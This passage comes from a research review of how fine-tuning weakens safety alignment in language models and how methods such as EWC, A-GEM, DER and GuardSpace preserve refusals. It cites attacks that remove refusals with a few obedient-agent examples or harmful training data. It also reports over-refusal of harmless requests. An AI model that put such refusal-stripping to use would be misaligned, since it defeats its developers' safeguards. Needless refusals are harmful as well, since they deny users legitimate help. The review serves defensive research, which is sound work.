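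To check whether the facts were still there, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the people left out of the retraining returned to nearly 100% for copies made after 150 steps, and to 96% for copies made at the end of training. The model must have kept the facts, because the retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test and nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's.

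Zheng and colleagues also ran a safety experiment, in which 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" cut the refusal rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and 10 refusals brought it back to about 99%. This recovery resembles the one with the invented people, but it is much weaker evidence that the original learning survived, because a model trained on 10 refusals can refuse an eleventh request by generalising, without retaining anything from its original alignment training.

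Their results on the TRACE sequence of tasks show that a single behavioural score can mislead. Llama 3 8B scored 71.3% on classifying the tone of financial statements just after learning the task. Three tasks later, after training on science questions, it scored 0%, which is worse than guessing. After one more task it was back to 62.4%, without further training on financial statements. The forgetting score would be 71 points if calculated at the low point, but 9 if calculated one task later. A score of zero on a multiple-choice task suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form. Testing at several stages and reading some of the answers would help to identify such cases.

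Until a developer repairs it, a model with an ASR of 60% answers 60% of the test requests, whether or not its alignment is recoverable. Recoverability matters for choosing a repair, but the repair itself also needs testing. Training on ten refusals could make a model refuse too much, and Guo and colleagues measured general abilities after recovery but not refusals of harmless requests. In the Align-10k models that had trained on 5,000 ordinary examples, recovery also lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen.

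### Hidden and eroded memories

Forgetting can be partly spurious and partly real. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on two sets of facts with answers from separate lists, then on new facts with answers only from the second list. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

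They traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts shared. Suppose the correct answer to an old question has a logit of 5, another answer from the same list has 3, and the answers in the new data have 2. If training adds 4 to the new answers on every question, they rise to 6 and rank first overall, but the correct answer still ranks first on its own list. Removing the shared shift puts the correct answer back on top. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, such as lowering one correct answer from 5 to 2.5, which no shared correction can undo.

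When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the old facts' logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, they recovered most of the lost facts by removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

They didn't test refusals, and Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that weakened refusal is not just a shift shared by all requests. Just before the model's answer, harmless requests stayed where they were on the harmfulness scale while harmful ones moved, some much further than others. The gap between the two groups' averages fell to 53% of its original size, and the spread of scores grew by 30%. A shared shift would have left both unchanged. The measurements cover only one direction in the model's internal state, so a shared shift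 in another direction could still contribute.

Zheng and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that the damage happens in the last layer. When they froze the lowest six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat during the obedient-agent training, the attack success rate was 1.2% instead of 99.8%, even though the last layers could still change. One possible reason is that changes in the lower layers alter the last layers' input. Another is that the partly frozen model hardly learned the new data, since its sample answers lack the obedient agent's usual opening.

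In the invented-people experiment, neither EWC nor gradient projection prevented the spurious forgetting. When the model reached nearly full accuracy on the new people, its accuracy on the original people was 13.5% with EWC, 13.3% with the best form of projection, and 11.2% with plain training. EWC's Fisher values did not distinguish the lower layers, where Zheng and colleagues think the disruption begins, from the others. Projection failed because the harmful direction varied between runs, with an average cosine of only 0.4. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised accuracy on the original people to 76.9%.

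### Reasoning and refusal in the same neurons

If reasoning and safety depend on the same parts of a network, training one could overwrite the other instead of bypassing it. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such shared parts. It uses the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for a rise in harmful answers that comes with stronger reasoning.

Some of this rise requires no training. Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests with its thinking mode off and 23.1% with it on. The weights were the same in both cases, so the increase didn't come from erasing the alignment training.

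Training on maths problems with worked solutions raised the rate of harmful answers by about 5 points on average across eight models. Training on copying exercises based on the same problems barely changed the rate, so exposure to the text of maths problems wasn't the cause. The style of the solutions mattered more. When Yan and colleagues rewrote the solutions to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first answer without checking it, the rate rose by about 15 points. When they removed the shortcuts, it rose by about 2 points on average.

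One study looked for neurons that matter for safety by comparing activations on harmful requests with activations on reworded versions that the models refused more reliably. Switching off the neurons with the largest differences raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points and lowered maths accuracy by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers by 2.2 points and maths accuracy by 7.3 points. This is evidence that safety and maths rely on some of the same neurons, but the selected neurons may be more active than random ones and matter for many tasks. Switching off random neurons that are equally active would test this.

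Their measure of interference, the Reciprocal Activation Shift, combines how much these neurons' activations shrink on safety requests (a) with how much they grow on maths (b). The score is 2ab/(a + b), so it is high only if both changes are large. It is 0.3 when a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and zero when either change is zero.

Across four models, the score's correlation with lost safety averaged 0.65, compared with 0.23 for the KL divergence on the new task. Each correlation used only eight checkpoints from a single training run, and any two quantities that grow steadily during a run will tend to correlate. With eight points, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and the four models' values were 0.30, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.89. The average correlation with lost safety was 0.54 for the growth in maths activations alone and 0.08 for the shrinkage in safety activations alone.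 Most of the score's predictive power therefore seems to come from how much the maths training changed the model, not from a measured loss in the safety neurons.

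## Do protection methods built on these measures preserve alignment?

If a measure correctly identifies the parts of a model that alignment depends on, protecting those parts during fine-tuning should keep the model aligned. Protection methods therefore test the measures, but imperfectly. Freezing every weight would preserve alignment without showing which weights matter, and a method based on a good measure can fail if its protection is too weak. Some methods also use stored safety examples during training, which can help preserve alignment even if the measure is poor.

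### Six methods on one safety-trained model

Alssum and colleagues compared six continual-learning methods. They first aligned a Llama 2 7B base model using 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems (GSM8K), on judging whether film reviews were positive (SST2), or on Python code. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge.

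Two of the methods were EWC and A-GEM. The others work as follows:

- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores the aligned model's logits on some safety examples and penalises the new model for departing from them.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last internal state on the customer's own data, so it needs no safety examples.
- Refresh Learning trains on stored safety examples and adds a small "unlearning" step, scaled by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, before each ordinary step.
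- MagMax merges the aligned and fine-tuned models, keeping for each weight whichever value is further from the base model's.

| Method | Maths ASR (%) | Maths score (%) | Reviews ASR (%) | Reviews score (%) | Code ASR (%) | Code score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
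| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

EWC did worst on maths, where it left the ASR at 44.8%. On code it reduced the ASR to 8.7%, but the model then solved only 8.5% of the coding problems, compared with 20.7% after plain fine-tuning. A-GEM kept the ASR below 2% on every task and lowered task performance by at most 2.2 points. Small differences in the code scores, such as the three-problem gap between DER and plain fine-tuning, mean little because the test has only 164 problems.

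The comparison favours A-GEM, DER and Refresh Learning because they could use 250 safety examples throughout the maths and reviews training, and 500 during the code training. EWC uses old data only to compute its Fisher values before fine-tuning starts. But access to safety data can't explain all the results, since LwF had none and still kept the ASR to 2.7% after maths training, although it also learned the least maths.

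EWC's results depend heavily on the penalty strength λ and on how researchers compute the Fisher values, and Alssum and colleagues report neither. On maths, the penalty barely restricted learning and gave little protection, while on code it restricted learning severely. The logistic example gives a reason to expect this difficulty with confident refusals, but the penalty could also just have been poorly tuned. Testing several values of λ would show whether EWC can reach a better trade-off between learning and protection.

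### When the new data is harmful

A-GEM did much worse when 10% of the customer's data consisted of harmful requests with answers. Its ASR rose to 16.6% on maths, 15.0% on reviews and 6.8% on code. DER's stayed at 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7%, while plain fine-tuning reached 77% to 87%. One likely reason is that A-GEM only cancels the predicted damage from each step. Some damage can still get through if the step is too large or the stored examples don't represent other requests, and A-GEM doesn't undo it unless the new data happens to help. DER's penalty grows as the outputs drift, which pulls them back.

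LwF failed when a larger share of the training data was harmful. With 20% harmful data, its ASR after maths training was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. The paper reports an ASR of 2.7% for LwF with 10% harmful data, but this may be an error. LwF's safety and task results at 10% are identical to its results on harmless data for both maths and reviews, and separate training runs would rarely match so exactly.

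The safer models also refused more harmless requests. After training on the partly harmful data, DER refused 9% to 16% of requests that only looked harmful, compared with about 1% for plain fine-tuning and 1% to 3% for LwF. Alssum and colleagues didn't run this test on A-GEM or EWC. They also don't report the rate for the aligned model before fine-tuning, so DER may have kept refusals the model already made rather than added new ones.

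### Preserving old behaviour or teaching new refusals

Replay can protect a model in two ways, by training it on stored safe answers or by keeping its outputs close to the original model's. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested the two separately. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were fine-tuned on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, and each replay method used the same 500 stored examples. The table shows results after the third task, averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused on OR-Bench-Hard, a deliberately difficult test.

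| Method | Mistral ASR (%) | Mistral over-refusal (%) | Llama ASR (%) | Llama over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Training on stored answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching the original logits (DER) | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching the logits preserved the original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Training on stored answers made Mistral far safer than it was originally, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless requests. An ASR well below the original is therefore a sign that a method has taught new behaviour, and ranking by ASR alone favours methods that do this. Scores on the three new tasks were similar for all the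 methods, so they did not reveal the extra refusals.

The experiment also measured changes in the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. On Mistral, the cosine similarity between the new and original directions was 0.74 after plain fine-tuning and 0.72 after training on stored answers, although the attack success rates were 69.6% and 1.0%. With logit matching, the similarity was 0.98. The similarity reflected how much the model had changed, but not whether the change made it safer.

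### Fisher-based protection over several tasks

The damage from training on one task can depend on the tasks before it. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Llama on science questions first, its attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, but when science came last, the final rate averaged 47.7%. A protection method that works on a single task may therefore have more damage to prevent in a sequence of tasks.

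In Bach and colleagues' four-task sequence, EWC protected some models more than others. It halved the average ASR of Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's only from 44.2% to 40.2% and Qwen3 4B's from 16.6% to 14.1%. The paper's text says that EWC made Llama less safe, which contradicts its table. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, Llama's ASR was 31.0% with EWC and 27.8% without, a gap smaller than the reported variation. Bach and colleagues designed their setting for trainers who have no safety data, so they may have computed the Fisher values from the task data. If they did, there is no particular reason to expect EWC to protect refusals.

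Their own method uses gradients but doesn't measure safety. From each batch, it trains on the 20% of examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. This gave average attack success rates of 10.2% for Qwen2.5, 18.3% for Llama and 6.0% for Qwen3, compared with 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8% when training on a random 20%. The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, unlike the models' usual style. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered attack success rates further, but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on examples that change the model less.

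*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the Fisher matrix more directly. It computes an empirical Fisher matrix for the LoRA parameters from 500 safety examples, finds the directions that account for 90% of the total eigenvalues, and reduces the task gradient along them. It removes that part of the gradient completely in layers with large Fisher values and leaves most of it in place in layers with small ones. It updates these directions after each task. It also adds a KL penalty on the safety examples and trains briefly on them if refusals drop by more than 5%.

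Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn lowered its combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias from 91.4 to 43.6 with plain LoRA, 52.1 with EWC and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Mixing 10% safety data into each task gave a score of 64.8. SafeAnchor's task performance was 61.4, close to plain LoRA's 62.7.

These scores don't isolate the effect of protecting the Fisher directions, because the KL penalty applied throughout and directly preserved outputs on the safety examples. The extra safety training probably contributed little, since it ran in only 3 of 15 cases. The first Fisher matrix may also be incomplete. LoRA normally starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so a matrix computed at that point can protect only B.

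The original model's combined score of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, a model would need at least 74% on TruthfulQA to reach it, whereas Bach and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly scored about 40% on that test. Different scoring rules for TruthfulQA might explain some of the gap.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name, which splits each LoRA update into a part it treats as critical to alignment and a part it treats as specific to the task. The method gets the first part by computing a Fisher matrix and projecting the update onto its most sensitive directions, then penalises that part in proportion to its Fisher values. Other penalties stabilise the task-specific part and discourage the two parts from changing the same weights.

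To test the method, they built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. They report that Llama 3 lost up to 50% less alignment than with ordinary fine-tuning, and that scores on standard language tasks were within a few points of full fine-tuning. The safe prompts are mostly plain questions, such as who discovered penicillin, so they would not show whether a model had begun refusing harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

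A more basic problem is that the method, as described, computes the Fisher matrix from the loss on the new task, not from safety data. The directions it labels critical to alignment are therefore the ones that matter most to the task, and penalising them holds back learning in general. Das and colleagues report that small movements along these directions sharply reduced refusal accuracy, but that could happen if the directions matter for language as a whole. Comparing the method with a general penalty that restricts learning equally would show whether singling out these directions adds anything.

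### Keeping the response to harmful requests fixed

Null-space methods protect a model's response to chosen inputs without first finding which weights matter. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called GuardSpace. It runs harmful prompts through the aligned model and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. It builds a projector P that removes every direction those inputs span, so PX = 0. During fine-tuning the layer computes with W′ + BAP, where W′ is fixed and A and B are trained. Because PX = 0, BAPX is also zero for any A and B, so training them doesn't change the layer's output on the recorded inputs.

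This is gradient projection memory with harmful prompts as the old task, so large steps and curvature can't break the protection.

The guarantee is exact only if the harmful prompts leave some directions unused. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 independent directions, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each supply 4,160 input vectors, enough to use them all. A projector built from every token would usually have to ignore directions that the prompts use only slightly, which makes the protection approximate.

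GuardSpace also chooses LoRA's starting values from the parts of each weight matrix that contribute least to the response to harmful prompts. An experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat tested the two components separately. The model was trained on maths problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the share of its answers to unseen malicious prompts that a classifier flagged.

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
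|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| GuardSpace without the special starting values | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The projector therefore provided nearly all the protection, and the model could still learn maths. The projector also worked on prompts that weren't used to build it, as long as it was built from enough prompts. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and levelled off at 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

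These results mostly concern deliberately harmful data. When models were trained only on maths problems, the harmful score was 8.8% with ordinary LoRA, 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with AsFT, an earlier method that penalises movement in harmful directions. There was little damage to prevent, and GuardSpace had no advantage over AsFT. The tests didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses a similar projector, computed once from the aligned model, for one weight matrix in each layer it protects. It also constrains the model's internal states.

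Protecting a safety subspace found in the weights has worked less well. Safe LoRA projects fine-tuning updates onto the directions in which an aligned model's weights differ from its unaligned version's. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, it left ASRs of 24.4% on maths, 72.4% on reviews and 35.5% on code. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examines the assumption behind such methods by comparing updates from useful and harmful fine-tuning with the main directions of the alignment update. It concludes that safety has no separate linear subspace. GuardSpace can work without one because it needs only directions that harmful prompts barely use.

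### Protecting capability from safety training

The same geometry should apply when safety training comes second and damages general ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* with a method named OGPSA. It computes one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. It then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the plane of those two gradients, and recomputes the plane every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the type of training.

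The protection method OGPSA was tested on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were trained on refusals and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Adding OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model across ten benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. But this average uses relative changes, which gives great weight to SimpleQA, a factual test on which the original models scored only 2% to 3%. Llama's SimpleQA score was 0.28% without OGPSA and 3.28% with it. That difference alone adds 15.8 points to Llama's average, more than the whole improvement. For Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for most of the improvement, about 7.5 points.

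On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, safety training cut Llama's score from 67.3% to 43.3% without OGPSA and to 57.7% with it. Qwen's score fell from 64.3% to 51.9% without OGPSA and to 64.0% with it. But Llama was less safe with OGPSA, refusing 45.8% of toxic requests from real conversations, compared with 59.4% without it. Qwen's refusal rate on the same test fell by only about 2 points.

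OGPSA also provides direct evidence that stored gradient directions go out of date. When Qwen was trained on refusals, a plane computed only once gave almost no protection on SimpleQA. Accuracy was 0.79% without projection, 1.02% with the fixed plane, and 3.61% with a plane refreshed every 30 steps.

It is less certain what the two gradients protect. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 maths problems, SimpleQA accuracy was still 3.44%. One explanation is that safety training on refusals makes a model decline ordinary questions, and that a gradient from almost any normal answers counteracts this. The paper used only the harmful requests from XSTest, so its XSTest results can't test this explanation.

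*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the same approach with reinforcement learning. It restricts safety updates to directions that leave each layer's output on general tasks unchanged.

### Choosing better safety examples

The simplest alternative to these methods is to mix safety examples into the new data. Pham and colleagues tested whether choosing the examples carefully makes a small number of them more effective. Their best strategy, behaviour-aware sampling, uses only refusals of harmful requests and spreads them evenly over categories of harm. They added these refusals to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained a Llama 2 7B model on the mixture. The table shows the ASR on prompts reworked to get past a model's defences.

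| Safety examples added | Random choice (%) | Refusals spread over categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples, but adding more examples made a much larger difference. According to the abstract, adding 0.05% more data reduced harmfulness by 41%. The matching result in the paper used a related selection method and 100 extra examples, which is 0.5% more data.

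The starting model in this experiment appears to be the base version of Llama 2, so the results may show how well a model learns refusals rather than how well it keeps them. A smaller test used the instruction-tuned Llama 3, which had already undergone alignment training. With 100 examples, careful selection lowered its harm score from 0.83 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 4.

### What success or failure says about each measure

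The Fisher results are the hardest to interpret. EWC usually but not reliably reduced the damage, and its failures could come from the penalty strength, the choice of data or the fact that EWC ignores interactions between parameters. These safety experiments also lack the control that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, an equal penalty on every weight. Without that control, even EWC's successes don't show that the Fisher values identified the weights that matter for refusal.

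A-GEM's success on harmless data supports the idea that gradient conflict contributes to the loss of safety, since the method changes a training step only when it detects a conflict. But the correction adds a step that lowers the loss on stored safety examples, just large enough to cancel the increase predicted from the ordinary step, so A-GEM is partly a form of replay. To separate the effect of removing conflict from the effect of extra safety training, researchers could compare A-GEM with a run that adds the same amount of safety training at random times.

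GuardSpace gives the best evidence that a geometric measure can locate something refusal depends on, in this case a set of layer inputs that harmful prompts share. Removing the projector brought back nearly all the damage but hardly changed maths accuracy, so the protection didn't come from the model learning less. Testing a projector that blocks the same number of random directions would be a useful further check.

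How well output matching preserves alignment depends on the inputs used. Matching the original logits on safety examples kept both harmful answers and needless refusals near their original rates, which is what preserving alignment should mean. Matching outputs on the new task gave mixed results: LwF protected refusals well on harmless data, but a KL penalty in Bach and colleagues' experiments lowered Qwen2.5's average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 33.5%. That penalty did not reduce task performance, so it may have been too weak to constrain the model much.
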